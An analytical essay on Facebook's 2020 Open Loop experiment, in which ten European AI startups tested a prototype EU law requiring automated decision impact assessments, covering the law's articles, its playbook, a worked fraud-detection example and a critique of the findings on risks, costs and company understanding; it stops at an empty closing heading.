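# Open Loop's AI Impact Assessment Experiment in Europe, 2020–2021

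## Why Facebook ran the experiment and how it was set up

Open Loop's AI impact assessment experiment tested a mock law on artificial intelligence, called the prototype law. Facebook (now Meta) ran the experiment with ten AI companies between September and November 2020. The prototype law required any organisation putting an AI system to use (a deployer) to assess the system's risks first. If a high risk was likely, the deployer had to carry out a fuller Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA). Each company chose one of its own systems, went through a shortened version of the assessment and told the organisers how it had gone. *AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) reports the results and uses them to make recommendations to EU lawmakers. Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade was Facebook's global policy lead for digital and AI ethics.

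Open Loop is a programme that Facebook started to test draft rules for technology with companies before the rules become law. The report came out on 11 January 2021, three months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Facebook launched the programme the same day with the post *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (2021).

### The dispute over high-risk AI

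The trial grew out of a disagreement about which AI systems need special rules and who should check them. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that puts policy options up for consultation before any bill exists. It proposed to limit new obligations to high-risk applications, which had to meet two conditions. The application had to belong to a sector where significant risks were to be expected, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the law would list these sectors exhaustively. The particular use also had to be likely to create significant risks. Healthcare would be on the list, but a hospital's appointment system would normally not count as high-risk because a fault in it does little damage. The Commission left room for exceptions, such as recruitment software and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a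 distance, for instance by their faces), which would count as high-risk in every sector.

An application that met the test would have to satisfy requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Before deployment, it would also have to pass a conformity assessment, a type of check that EU law already requires for many products. The assessment could include testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithms and the data used in development.

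Facebook sent in its comments in mid-June, and Nick Clegg, its vice-president for global affairs, summarised them a day later in *Collaborating on the future of AI governance in the EU* (2020). In the summary, Facebook asked the Commission to define the sectors and subsectors more precisely and to avoid vague terms such as "immaterial damage", but did not object to listing sectors as such. It objected to the conformity assessment, which it took to mean a review by regulators or outside auditors and which it said "risks unnecessarily overburdening AI developers". It wanted companies to assess their own risks instead, as they already did under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

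The GDPR's tool for this is the Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA). Under Article 35, an organisation that plans to process personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk must first describe the processing, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out how it will reduce them. The organisation does this itself, and must consult the data protection authority before processing the data only if a high risk would remain despite its measures. Many AI systems already require a DPIA. For example, Poland's authority requires one for AI that assesses creditworthiness, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2020).

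Facebook proposed extending this model from personal data to automated decisions. As Andrade and Kontschieder describe it, legislation would contain the basic duty to carry out an ADIA, while codes of conduct, standards and similar "soft law" would provide a taxonomy of harms, a step-by-step method, and examples of uses presumed to be high-risk. A company could rebut that presumption by documenting suitable mitigating measures. Regulators would act against companies that failed to assess a system properly or to take reasonable measures, but would have a say before deployment only if the risk remained high after mitigation.

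Under the Commission's scheme, the law would largely settle whether a system was high-risk, and a check would follow before deployment. Facebook proposed that the company make that judgement, with the authorities mostly getting involved afterwards. It argued that the organisation running a system is best placed to know its risks, and that blanket reviews would hold back innovation. But that organisation also has a commercial interest in the outcome of the assessment.

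Like industry, the EDPS wanted to build on the DPIA. In its opinion on the White Paper, it recommended that a DPIA should decide whether an application that processes personal data is high-risk, and that the application's sector should only create a presumption that an assessment is needed. Unlike Facebook, which was worried about the burden on developers, the EDPS was worried about the burden on individuals' fundamental rights. It found the Commission's definition of high risk too narrow, wanted basic safeguards for every AI application whatever its risk, and suggested forbidding some uses from the outset.

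Andrade and Kontschieder call the Commission's approach prescriptive because it lists in advance which systems count as high-risk. They call Facebook's procedural because each organisation follows set steps to find out whether its system is high-risk. Canada was developing another design for its federal agencies, a questionnaire of about 60 questions in which half of the answers raise a system's risk score and the other half, on mitigation, lower it. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five tiers, from no extra duties to prohibition. But few procedures were detailed enough for a company to use, and none had wide support.

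### Testing a law before it exists

Facebook tested its idea through policy prototyping, which means drafting a rule and having the people it would bind apply it in a limited trial. The technique comes from product design, where a team has users try an early version before building the finished product. Andrade and Kontschieder argue that legislators debate proposed laws at length but seldom try them out, so laws take effect before anyone knows whether they work. They expect the method to help most where technology changes faster than legislation can. A prototype can show fairly cheaply which words the people bound by a rule misread, but not how a statute fares once courts interpret it and regulators impose fines.

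Andrade and Kontschieder thought risk assessment suited the method because the prototype law put duties only on the companies that took part, so nobody outside the trial could be harmed. Patients, bank customers and other people affected by the systems were therefore not test subjects. Open Loop's *How we work*, a later description of the method, includes civil society organisations in the ideal consortium to represent such people, alongside policymakers, academics and companies. Andrade and Kontschieder write that the closing workshop of the 2020 trial was intended for the participating companies, policy representatives from the EU and its member states, academics and industry peers.

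In Europe, Facebook tested a draft law that had grown out of its own reply to a consultation, not one from a public authority. In Singapore, by contrast, where Open Loop ran a parallel trial with 12 companies, Facebook and two government bodies tested ideas based on the country's existing AI governance framework. Andrade and Kontschieder stress, however, that the European draft was meant only to explore one option and was not a legislative proposal.

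### The companies and their systems

Facebook designed and ran the trial with Considerati, a consulting firm that contributed to the methodology, content and analysis. Considerati had already taken a procedural approach in 2018, when it and the Dutch platform ECP published an AI impact assessment as a set of questions for organisations to answer. The prototype law came with a playbook that explained how to comply. Andrade and Kontschieder describe the ten companies as co-creators of this framework, although on their timetable the companies were introduced to the law in week one and could comment on the text and propose edits from then on.

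The organisers selected willing startups from various sectors, all with their base or key operations in Europe. Each company chose its own system for the test, but the system had to affect people. More than half of the companies already had experience with risk assessments, mainly data protection impact assessments (DPIAs).

| Company | Country | System chosen | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro.ai | Israel | Infrastructure for building and retraining machine-learning models | 1–4 |
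| Evo Pricing | Italy, UK | Pricing, promotion, forecasting and supply decisions | 1–4 |
| Feedzai | Portugal, US | Fraud scoring of applications for bank accounts | 1–4 |
| Irida Labs | Greece | Detection of people, vehicles and objects in camera images | 1–4 |
| Keepler | Spain | Sorting of insurance claims and extraction of their contents | 1–4 |
| NAIX | Germany | Removal or masking of personal information in documents | 1–4 |
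| RiAtlas | Italy | Classification of patients' health from clinical and smartwatch data | 1–4 |
| Rogervoice | France | Conversion between speech and text for deaf people's phone calls | 1–4 |
| Reface | Ukraine | Face-swapping in photos and videos | 1 |
| Unbabel | Portugal | Machine translation for customer support | 1 |

Unbabel and Reface took part only in the first week, which left at most eight companies to carry out the assessment and test the playbook. One of them, Allegro.ai, sells tools that other firms use to build AI, and it assessed a hypothetical computer-vision application that a customer might run on its platform. The stakes varied considerably among the other companies' systems. Feedzai's system helps decide who gets a bank account, but banking was not among the sectors the Commission had given as examples, so the system is a fair example of what the two sides were arguing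 about.

### Four weeks of testing

The project was to last six weeks, four of them for the core testing. After a kick-off workshop, the companies spent week one getting to know the prototype law. The organisers asked them how they understood its key terms and what experience they had with impact assessments. In week two, each company simulated an ADIA on its chosen system and recorded the outcome in templates that followed the law's minimum contents. In week three, the companies considered whether the requirements were clear, applicable to their own situations, and useful.

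The organisers withheld the playbook until week four to imitate what often happens when a general law comes into force and the supervisory authority publishes guidance later. Participants then reported how the playbook would have changed the assessment they had already done. This gives only a loose before-and-after comparison, because the same people saw the law first and the playbook second, and by week four they had also had two more weeks to think about their system. No separate group received the playbook at the start. No company classified its system by the Commission's test of sector and use either, so the trial contains no direct comparison of the two approaches.

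Andrade and Kontschieder collected the answers through weekly surveys in a smartphone application. They call this mobile ethnography, a product research technique in which people record what they do in their own surroundings. They knew of no earlier use of it in law and policy. Some questions were multiple choice or used a rating scale. Others let companies reply with text, audio, video, mind maps or flowcharts. At the closing workshop, the organisers presented preliminary findings and followed up on themes from the surveys. Companies gave feedback on the experience as a whole in a final, anonymous survey.

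To make it easier for companies to take part, the organisers promised that nobody would have to disclose proprietary or sensitive information and that the programme would not judge products. This was a sensible way to encourage candid replies from startups, but it means the evidence consists of what the companies said about their own systems. Nobody independently examined those systems to see which risks the companies had overlooked.

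### What the test measured, and its limits

Andrade and Kontschieder judged the prototype law by three criteria. *Understanding* meant that those bound by the law could tell what it required of them. *Effectiveness* meant that the law contributed to its goal of making developers and deployers aware of their systems' risks and getting them to find ways to reduce those risks. *Cost* covered the resources needed for compliance and oversight, and in principle side effects such as lost innovation or infringed rights.

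For effectiveness they broke the goal down into four things that a deployer should be able to do:

1. identify the risks that its system may pose to people's rights and freedoms;
2. determine how significant those risks are;
3. formulate measures to mitigate them;
4. assess whether the measures remove the risks or bring the residual risk down to an acceptable level.

All four describe the quality of an assessment, not whether it leaves a bank customer or a patient better protected. A four-week simulation could hardly have measured that.

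The report acknowledges that the experiment had too few participants to produce representative figures, and says the main aim was qualitative feedback. A small sample is reasonable for finding confusing words in a draft, but it gives little support to claims about how companies in general would behave. The report also acknowledges that time was short. It estimates that a comprehensive risk assessment can take from three months to more than a year, so the companies did a "high-level" version without full documentation, and their figures for the time a real ADIA would need are estimates.

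No regulator enforced the prototype law, so companies faced no penalty for skipping a step or admitting to a risk. This may have made them both less thorough and more frank than they would be under a real statute. Andrade and Kontschieder suggest that regulators join future trials to test enforcement.

All the participants were startups or scale-ups, and the authors acknowledge that the results may not apply to medium-sized or multinational firms. They prioritised small companies to find out whether organisations with few resources could comply. Facebook, which by its own account used AI for everything from ranking posts to detecting hate speech, did not assess any of its own systems in the experiment.

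## What the mock law and its guide required

The prototype law was written like a short EU statute, with 21 recitals that give reasons and explain terms, and five articles that contain the rules. In real EU legislation only the articles create binding duties, so it matters whether a requirement appears in an article or a recital. Andrade and Kontschieder print the full text and the playbook in an annex.

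The law covered "automated decision-making systems" rather than AI, so that its rules would not depend on one technology. Article 3 defines such a system as a computational process, based on machine learning, statistics, AI or other data processing, that makes a decision or helps a person make one. Both a simple statistical score that a clerk looks up and a neural network that acts alone would count. Recital 2 exempts people who use a system privately, but not the company that supplies it to them.

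### The four actors

Article 3 distinguishes four parties. If a hospital uses software that recommends treatments, they are:

- *Developer:* the company responsible for building the software.
- *User:* the hospital, which deploys the software for its own purposes.
- *End-user:* the doctor who receives the recommendation and acts on it.
- *Subject:* the patient, whom the decision affects directly or indirectly.

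The law's "user" is therefore the deployer, not the person at the screen. One party can have several roles. A company that builds and runs its own system is both developer and deployer. Recital 8 gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car, who could be user, end-user and subject at once.

The deployer must assess risk, though it often knows less about the model than the developer. Under recital 16, a deployer that needs the developer's help is responsible for getting it, but no article obliges the developer to give it.

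### Article 4: the duty to assess risk

Before deploying any system, the deployer must assess the risks to the rights and freedoms of people and organisations (Article 4.1). The article prescribes no method for this initial assessment. Article 2 complicates the duty by limiting the whole law to systems that may result in a high risk. Under a literal reading, a deployer would have no duty to assess its system unless it already knew the system might be high-risk. The sensible reading is that every deployer must do the initial assessment and only some must go further.

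Under Article 4.2, a deployer must carry out a full ADIA if a high risk is likely. Under Recital 11, a risk is high when there is a significant chance of a significant adverse impact on rights and freedoms. The impact can come from the system's decision or from what people do because of it. Examples in Recital 12 include death or injury, financial loss, damage to reputation, and interference with privacy or free speech.

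Article 4.3 names three cases that always require a full ADIA:

- potential unfair bias or discrimination, for example in prices, employment or access to services;
- potential loss of control or agency, including economic or psychological manipulation;
- large-scale use, including profiling and systematic monitoring, that may affect communities or society as a whole.

Recital 19 adds surveillance, which Article 4.3 leaves out. The word "potential" makes the test easy to meet, since almost any system that sorts people could be biased. Article 4.3 is prescriptive, like the Commission's plan, but it lists kinds of harm rather than economic sectors, so a bank and a game studio would face the same test.

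A full ADIA must contain at least four things (Article 4.4):

1. a detailed description of the system, its design, training, data and purpose;
2. an assessment of the quality, integrity and representativeness of the training data;
3. an assessment of the risks, especially to subjects and end-users;
4. the measures planned to address those risks, including safeguards and security.

Finally, Article 4.5 requires the deployer to consult the supervisory authority before deployment if the ADIA indicates a high risk that "can or will not be mitigated". The words "will not" seem to include a deployer that could reduce the risk but chooses not to. Recital 18 is narrower and mentions only risks that the deployer believes it cannot reduce by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost. Neither passage specifies what the authority may do once consulted, or whether the deployer must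 wait for an answer. The deployer also judges for itself whether the risk is still high, so if it underestimates the risk, the authority might never hear of the system.

### Article 5 and a gap in the drafting

Article 5 governs how developers and deployers run their organisations. Both must have internal oversight and a risk management system, with monitoring and reporting. Their top management must stay involved and state the ethical values that guide the work. Both must also be able to show that their measures are adequate to mitigate the risk.

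Under recital 16, the risk should be at an acceptable level once the assessment is complete, meaning that the system has no significant adverse effect on subjects' rights and freedoms. To know whether the risk is acceptable, a deployer has to rate each risk and then judge what remains after its measures, but Article 4.4 does not expressly require either step. A company could meet the article's minimum by naming biased data as a risk and regular audits as the measure, without stating how serious the bias was or how far the audits would reduce it, and without justifying the residual risk.

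Article 5.4 comes closest to filling this gap, because the deployer must be able to show that its measures are adequate, but it does not have to do so in the ADIA. The templates that the companies filled in during week two also called for a description of risks and measures, but not for a rating or judgement of the remaining risk. Andrade and Kontschieder acknowledge the gap, and it is one reason they later amended Article 4.

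### The playbook's formula and ten steps

The playbook was guidance, so a company could comply with the law in some other way. It begins with a formula:

*risk = probability that a disruptive event occurs × severity of its negative impact*

Probability depends on factors such as the model's complexity, how new the field of use is, and how much testing the developer has done. Severity depends on the context. The playbook has no scale for either and no threshold for high risk, so each deployer has to invent its own. If a deployer rates both from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, a rare disaster (1 × 5) gets the same score as a trivial fault that happens constantly (5 × 1), although few people would treat them alike.

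The playbook then breaks the assessment into ten steps:

1. Describe the system, its goal, its context and the people involved.
2. Assess how automation changes the existing situation, including any benefits.
3. Find the root cause of each change, such as a model too complex to explain.
4. Determine how each change affects the various stakeholders, and which values are at stake.
5. Look for tensions between those values.
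6. Determine how likely the negative impact is.
7. Identify possible design changes, alternatives and mitigating measures.
8. Assess how these would affect other stakeholders, for better or worse.
9. Decide which to adopt, in light of AI principles, laws and norms.
10. Implement and document the changes.

A deployer can stop after step 6 and use the result as a quick scan to see whether it needs a full ADIA. By then it has estimated the impact and its probability, which are the two parts of the formula. The quick scan supplies the method that Article 4.1 lacks. For a full ADIA, the deployer completes and documents all ten steps.

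The ten steps only partly fill the gap in Article 4.4. They include considering probability and impact, but not applying the formula again after the deployer has chosen its measures. Yet the residual risk determines whether the deployer must consult the authority.

### Values and harms

For step 4, the playbook lists eleven values: privacy and data protection, personal autonomy, human dignity, liberty, fairness, responsibility, accountability, democracy, the rule of law, material well-being, and transparency. It defines each value and describes how AI might affect it. Fairness, for instance, covers both a just distribution of benefits and burdens and a fair way of making decisions. A system can be unfair in the second sense if people cannot contest its decisions.

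A table of 26 example harms connects these values to particular uses of AI. Its three parts cover economic harm to individuals, psychological harm to individuals, and collective harm. Each row lists a root cause, an effect, a potential harm, the values at stake, and an example.

One row in the economic part lists unknowingly discriminatory data as the root cause and unintentional discrimination as the effect. The potential harm is that people lose economic opportunities or have fewer choices, and the values at stake are fairness, material well-being and human dignity. The example is a hiring algorithm that favours young white men because its training data reflects past hiring. A row on collective harms has almost the same root cause, but the values at stake are the rule of law and equality, and the example is a tool for predicting reoffending. A deployer that reads both rows has to consider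 harm to society as well as to the rejected applicant.

The playbook cites a 2017 chart in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unfairness By Algorithm* for the distinction between individual and collective harms. A later edition, the Forum's *Potential Harms And Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision making and Generative AI* (2025), extends the chart to generative AI. The playbook's table leaves out the 2017 chart's labels for whether a harm is illegal or merely unfair, so a startup without a lawyer could not tell from the table which problems the law required it to fix.

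The table also has no category for physical harm, even though recital 12 begins its examples with loss of life or injury. This omission is serious for a company such as RiAtlas, whose system classifies patients' health.

### Feedzai's fraud detection, step by step

Feedzai assessed its system before it saw the playbook, but the risks and measures it reported can illustrate the ten steps.

*Step 1.* The system bases its fraud scores on demographic data that applicants fill in. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) explains that the typical fraudster applies under a stolen or invented identity and quickly uses up the account's credit. Feedzai is the developer, the bank is the deployer, the bank's fraud analyst is an end-user and the applicant is the subject. Article 4 would therefore have required the bank, as deployer, to do the assessment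 that Feedzai did in the trial.

*Steps 2 and 3.* Automation lets a bank screen every application the same way, but it can repeat the same mistake across a group of people. Feedzai saw a risk that its system would flag honest applicants as fraudsters (false positives) more often in some groups than in others. The groups might differ by age, gender, employment status, postcode or income. Feedzai also looked for causes outside its own data. People without a bank account cannot get credit, and without credit they cannot show that they are creditworthy.

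*Step 4.* Andrade and Kontschieder reprint one completed template that carries no company name but matches Feedzai's system. According to the template, people whom the bank wrongly turns away can suffer economic harm, at a time when the pandemic was moving payments online, and social mobility often depends on access to credit. Privacy is also at risk because applications contain identity documents, addresses, jobs and incomes, though the bank anonymises this data before the developer uses it. The system therefore affects fairness, material well-being and privacy, and the possibility of unfair access to a service is enough to require a full ADIA under Article 4.3.

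*Step 5.* The main tension is between stopping fraud and letting honest people open accounts. Fairness is also in tension with privacy, because checking whether the system treats older or poorer applicants worse requires data on their age and income.

*Step 6.* A small calculation shows what estimating the probability involves. All its numbers are invented. A bank receives applications from 10,000 honest people and 100 fraudsters under 50, and from the same numbers aged 50 or over. It can approve everyone or use one of three models:

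| Option (invented figures) | Fraudsters caught, of 200 | Honest under-50s refused | Honest over-50s refused | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 99% |
| Original model | 140 | 200 | 600 | 70% | 15% | 96% |
| Original model, refusing only the most suspicious | 120 | 100 | 300 | 60% | 23% | 98% |
| Fairer model | 130 | 350 | 450 | 65% | 14% | 96% |

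With the original model, an honest older applicant has a 6% chance of refusal, compared with 2% for an honest younger one. A quick scan would stop there and produce a clear warning.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides the problem because the bank scores best by approving everyone. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) makes the same point about real applications, of which about 1% are fraudulent. The playbook therefore rejects plain accuracy for systems whose decisions affect people, and tells deployers to weigh recall (the share of fraudsters the system catches) against precision (the share of refused applicants who are fraudsters).

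Whether precision or recall matters more depends on whom each kind of mistake harms. For breast cancer screening, the playbook favours high recall because a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. For fraud detection, it suggests higher precision may be preferable, even if some fraudsters get through. In the third row of the table, the bank follows that advice, missing 20 more fraudsters but wrongly refusing 400 fewer people. But older applicants are still three times as likely as younger ones to be wrongly refused. The precision figure combines both groups, so the bank also has to compare their false-positive rates, a kind of fairness testing the playbook recommends separately.

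*Step 7.* Feedzai reported four measures:

- choosing among models by fairness as well as predictive accuracy;
- monitoring the live system for missing data or an unusual number of flagged applications;
- auditing it for bias every month, and retraining it if necessary;
- having data scientists and fraud analysts check explanations for a sample of its predictions.

Only the choice of model makes the system fairer from the start, since the other measures mostly help staff notice when something has gone wrong. While the trial was under way, Feedzai's researchers described a way to choose the model. In *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) trained many models with different settings, scored each on accuracy and fairness, and found that models with similar accuracy could differ widely in fairness. Outsiders can now try such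 methods on artificial data that Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) generated from real account applications in *Turning the Tables*.

*Step 8.* In their 2021 study of more than 500,000 real applications, Cruz and colleagues measured how much less fraud is caught when models are chosen partly for fairness. They aimed to refuse no more than 5% of honest applicants. They divided the lowest false-positive rate of any age group by the highest, so 100% would mean equal treatment. When they took fairness into account, this ratio rose from 35% to 74%, while the share of fraud caught fell from 68% to 64%. The fairer models approved an average of 411 more honest older applicants a month.

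The last row of the invented table has a similar pattern, but younger people are also worse off. Compared with the original model, the bank catches ten fewer fraudsters. It wrongly refuses 150 fewer older people but 150 more younger ones, so the total number of wrongful refusals stays the same. Step 8 is meant to identify side effects like this.

In steps 9 and 10, the bank must choose a model, put it into use and document the changes. Banks must comply with anti-fraud rules, but Cruz and colleagues note that the EU regards having a bank account as a basic right. Even with the fairer model, 4.5% of honest older applicants would be refused an account. The bank must consult the supervisory authority if it considers that a high risk, but can go ahead if it considers the risk acceptable. Neither the prototype law nor the playbook gives a figure for how much risk is acceptable.

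## What the companies understood, found and missed

The companies told the organisers that the prototype law was clear, but only half were confident they could carry out its requirements. Andrade and Kontschieder see a wide gap between understanding the idea of an assessment and doing one, which the companies' comments on particular terms help to explain.

### Terms that the companies read differently

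The companies disagreed about whether the definition of an "automated decision-making system" was clear. They liked that it covered both systems that act alone and systems that support a person, and that it was not limited to one technique. But some could not tell whether a decision a person made with the system's help was part of the system. Others wondered how broadly to read the word "facilitates". One company pointed out that software that only turns data into charts also helps people decide, so the law might cover it.

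At the closing workshop, participants complained that the term was too narrow. Programs that transcribe speech or search through documents do not make decisions in the usual sense, but they can affect people's rights. This was a problem for the group because Rogervoice transcribes calls, NAIX removes personal details from documents, Unbabel translates and Reface swaps faces. Andrade and Kontschieder think the definition probably covers such systems, but that the label may mislead the companies that run them.

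"Large scale" caused more trouble, and it matters because large-scale use is one of the three cases in which Article 4.3 always requires a full ADIA. The companies measured scale in very different ways:

- Allegro.ai set the threshold at customers with more than a million annotated entries.
- Unbabel counted the words and sentences needed to train its models.
- Rogervoice thought of the range of languages, accents and ages that its service has to handle.
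- Irida Labs considered how many people a camera films and for how long, for example at the entrance to a shopping centre.

The article concerns use that may affect communities or society as a whole, so Irida Labs came closest to its meaning. Unbabel's measure would require a full ADIA for a huge translation model with only a few customers.

Some companies thought that only the three cases listed in Article 4.3 required an ADIA, although Article 4.2 requires one whenever a high risk is likely. Others wanted to add cases, such as privacy violations, misuse and feedback loops. In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. If a model is used to send more police to districts with many past arrests, they will make more arrests there, which will then seem to confirm that those districts need more police.

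Companies were also split on the duty to assess the quality, integrity and representativeness of training data. Keepler said people could interpret these words differently and asked for guidelines. NAIX said representativeness is hard to judge "when the true population is not known", a problem that guidelines cannot fully solve. A company may not learn who its system affects until the system is running, but the law requires the assessment before deployment.

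### Allegro.ai, the company without a role

Almost all the companies found the law's four roles mostly clear and useful, but the word "user" was potentially confusing because in everyday speech it does not mean the deployer. Andrade and Kontschieder seem to confuse the two meanings themselves when they write that the GDPR would call the law's users "subjects". The closest GDPR equivalent of a deployer is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

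Allegro.ai had a bigger problem because it fitted none of the roles. It provides infrastructure on which other firms develop, run and monitor AI systems, and it told the organisers that it does not build those systems itself. It therefore had to assess a hypothetical application.

The prototype law does not settle whether a platform company such as Allegro.ai has duties. Under Article 3, any party that contributes to a system's development or deployment is an "actor", which would include Allegro.ai, but Articles 4 and 5 put duties only on developers and deployers. Recital 4 says that a developer may provide only the learning algorithm, while Article 3 defines the developer as the party responsible for the system's technical development. A platform company could conclude from Recital 4 that it has duties, or from Article 3's definition that it has none.

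Andrade and Kontschieder also distinguish between companies that supply a learning algorithm and companies that supply a pre-trained model. Algorithm suppliers have no control over the training data or the eventual use. Suppliers of pre-trained models have already chosen the data, so their work affects the system's later decisions more directly, and the deployer needs to know the model's limits to assess it properly. They conclude that the law needs more roles and a clearer division of responsibility. Only one company exposed this gap, but one case that doesn't fit is enough to show that a list of roles is incomplete.

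### Functional and structural risks

All the companies found risks in their systems. Most were what Andrade and Kontschieder call functional risks, which come from how a system is built and runs. Examples are biased data, poor accuracy, and staff who lack the skills to use the system. The companies found far fewer structural risks, which come from how a system's use affects people and society. These include lost autonomy, unequal access to services, and too much reliance on automated decisions.

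The distinction draws on a 2016 review by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, *The Ethics of Algorithms: Mapping the Debate*, which sorted ethical concerns about algorithms into six types. Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues restate these types in *The Ethics of Algorithms* and still find them useful. Three are epistemic, meaning they are about the evidence an algorithm produces. The evidence may be inconclusive, because a correlation does not show a cause; inscrutable, because nobody can follow how the algorithm reached its result; or misguided, because the data behind it is poor. Two are normative and concern the effects of acting on that evidence, which are unfair outcomes and "transformative effects", such as changes to people's autonomy. The sixth, traceability, belongs to both groups, because it is hard to find the cause of a harm and to say who is responsible for it.

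Functional risks roughly match the epistemic concerns and structural risks the normative ones, but a single problem can involve both. In Feedzai's case, a model that wrongly flags more people in one age group has a functional fault, and refusing those people bank accounts is a structural effect. A company's answer may therefore count as functional or structural depending on which part of the problem it mentions. Andrade and Kontschieder do not explain how they sorted such answers, and they give no count of either kind.

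The answers they print do support their general point. Irida Labs described its training data in detail. It rejects blurred or badly lit images, and for a system that monitors a car park it wants images in sunshine, rain and snow. These are good precautions against technical failure. But Irida Labs' software also detects people, and the company did not discuss in its answer whether it detects different groups of people equally well.

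Companies would notice functional risks first because engineers have to deal with them anyway to make a product work. Some companies had already found these risks in earlier assessments, such as DPIAs. The week-two template called for companies to include risks they had already dealt with, but Andrade and Kontschieder do not report how many of the risks were new, so it is unclear how many the companies found because of the prototype law.

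### Measures without a measure of risk

The companies were confident they could find ways to reduce the risks they had identified, especially those that had done DPIAs before. At Keepler, people can review a sample of the documents the system has sorted and correct its mistakes. RiAtlas presents its classification as a suggestion, which a doctor can accept, change or reject. NAIX teaches its clients what its software cannot do. Most of the companies' measures were meant to keep decisions accurate and fair and to protect personal data.

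Most companies did not work out how serious each risk was, so they could not tell which ones to deal with first. Andrade and Kontschieder admit that they gathered too little information to know whether the companies overlooked this step or did not know how to do it. The missing requirement in Article 4.4 probably contributed.

The companies also struggled to judge whether their measures would work. RiAtlas was very confident about finding risks but less confident that its measures were adequate. To prevent misleading videos, Reface suggested watermarks, community guidelines and reviews of what people create. It would be difficult to find out how well these worked even after the app was in use, and harder before then, which is when the law requires the assessment.

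Some companies concluded that they had dealt with their risks but did not have enough analysis or documentation to support this. Feedzai, which the law would have regulated, raised an obvious objection to self-assessment. It worried that, without guidance on how to assess measures, the law might leave too much to the deployer's discretion. Another participant suggested that deployers should have to explain why they chose particular measures over others and how those measures made the risk acceptable.

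### Which steps the companies took without the playbook

After reading the playbook in week four, companies reported which of its ten steps they had already taken when they had only the law to work from:

| Step | Companies that took it |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system | 100% |
| 2. Assess how automation changes the situation | 80% |
| 3. Find the root cause of the change | 60% |
| 4. Determine the impact on stakeholders and values | 100% |
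| 5. Look for tensions between values | 60% |
| 6. Determine how likely the negative impact is | 60% |
| 7. Identify possible changes and measures | 60% |
| 8. Assess the consequences of those measures | 40% |
| 9. Decide which to adopt | 60% |
| 10. Implement and document | 80% |

Andrade and Kontschieder take this as evidence that the playbook added steps that companies would otherwise have missed, but they do not say how many companies answered. All the figures are multiples of 20%, which fits five respondents but not the eight companies that remained after week one, since each of the eight would account for 12.5%. This is only an inference, because they mention at least six companies when they discuss reactions to the playbook, and eight respondents would also fit if they had rounded to the nearest 10%. If there were five, the difference between 60% and 80% is a single company.

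The table is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Every respondent claimed to have determined the impact on stakeholders and values, a step that should have brought up structural risks, yet most companies paid these risks little attention. At least 60% said they had considered both impact and probability, the two parts of the playbook's formula for risk, but most companies did not determine how significant their risks were. They may have considered the two without combining them. More respondents also said they had implemented and documented changes than said they had identified any. Perhaps some counted a step as done if they had touched on it at all.

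### What the companies saw after reading the playbook

The companies found the lists of values and harms especially useful. Four of them found risks that, according to Andrade and Kontschieder, they had not identified before:

- *Evo* had not considered personal autonomy. Its software helps shops offer the right product at the right time and price, and the company now asked how this affects a shopper's freedom to choose.
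- *RiAtlas* saw that insurers might use its health classifications to personalise their policies. It also saw a risk to equal access to healthcare, because its system helps determine what care a patient needs.
- *Rogervoice* saw a risk of discrimination. It has little voice data for some accents and age groups, so its transcriptions may be worse for those people.
- *Irida Labs* saw a possible risk to material well-being, though Andrade and Kontschieder do not explain what it was.

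RiAtlas's insurance example is the best evidence that the playbook helped. The harm would come from another company's use of accurate results, so testing the model would not have revealed it. The Rogervoice example is weaker because the company had already said, in its earlier answer about "large scale", that good transcription had to account for accents and ages. The playbook seems to have helped it see a known technical problem as a possible injustice, which is useful, but it did not find a new risk.

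The playbook may also have steered the companies towards its own examples. Its table of harms includes personalised car insurance and several ways of influencing consumers, which are similar to the risks RiAtlas and Evo identified. A checklist can remind people of the risks it lists, but it may also make them less likely to look for others. The new risks reported for RiAtlas did not include physical injury, the category missing from the playbook, though the company may have considered it earlier.

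Andrade and Kontschieder state that all participants would change their assessment after reading the playbook, but write "the overwhelming majority" in their recommendations. Both claims are based on what companies said they would do. No independent reviewer compared an assessment made using only the law with a revised one, so the trial cannot show whether the changes would have been improvements. A company could, for example, add a paragraph on autonomy to its assessment without changing its product.

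The one specific report of a change to a product comes from Evo's chief executive, Fantini (2023), who writes in *An Open Loop Is Critical for Innovative AI* that the exercise led the company to increase the number of editable settings by 16%. He says this gave Evo's clients more direct control and, according to simulations, would make the algorithm more accurate. But the clients are the businesses that use the software, and the risk identified with the playbook was to the autonomy of their customers. The change may be a good one without addressing that risk.

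In the final anonymous survey, several other companies said they were thinking of using parts of the framework in their procedures. At the workshop, companies said they would consider showing their assessments to clients to win trust and stand out from competitors. These benefits could lead firms to do an ADIA even if no law required it, but could also tempt them to make the results look good.

### Five to 50 hours

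When the organisers asked how long an ADIA would take, the most common estimate was between 5 and 50 hours, a range too wide to be much help to a startup setting a budget. All the companies would involve both legal and technical staff, and some would also need outside lawyers, who can be expensive for a small firm.

Fifty hours of work does not necessarily conflict with the paper's figure of three months to more than a year for a comprehensive assessment, because a company can spread those hours over several months. But the companies had done only the shortened version, and the organisers did not measure how long it took.

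The question also covered only the assessment itself, not the cost of the measures, the cost of monitoring the system or any lost revenue. Recital 17 requires deployers to update the assessment regularly, so the work would not end after the first 50 hours. Companies that already do DPIAs could reuse some of their results, but others would have to start from scratch.

Andrade and Kontschieder conclude that the investment would be significant but that they have no concrete evidence that it would be too burdensome. This fairly describes what they found, but it does not show that the burden would be acceptable. A company can hardly know that without having completed a full ADIA or paid for its consequences.

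### "Partly successful" or successful?

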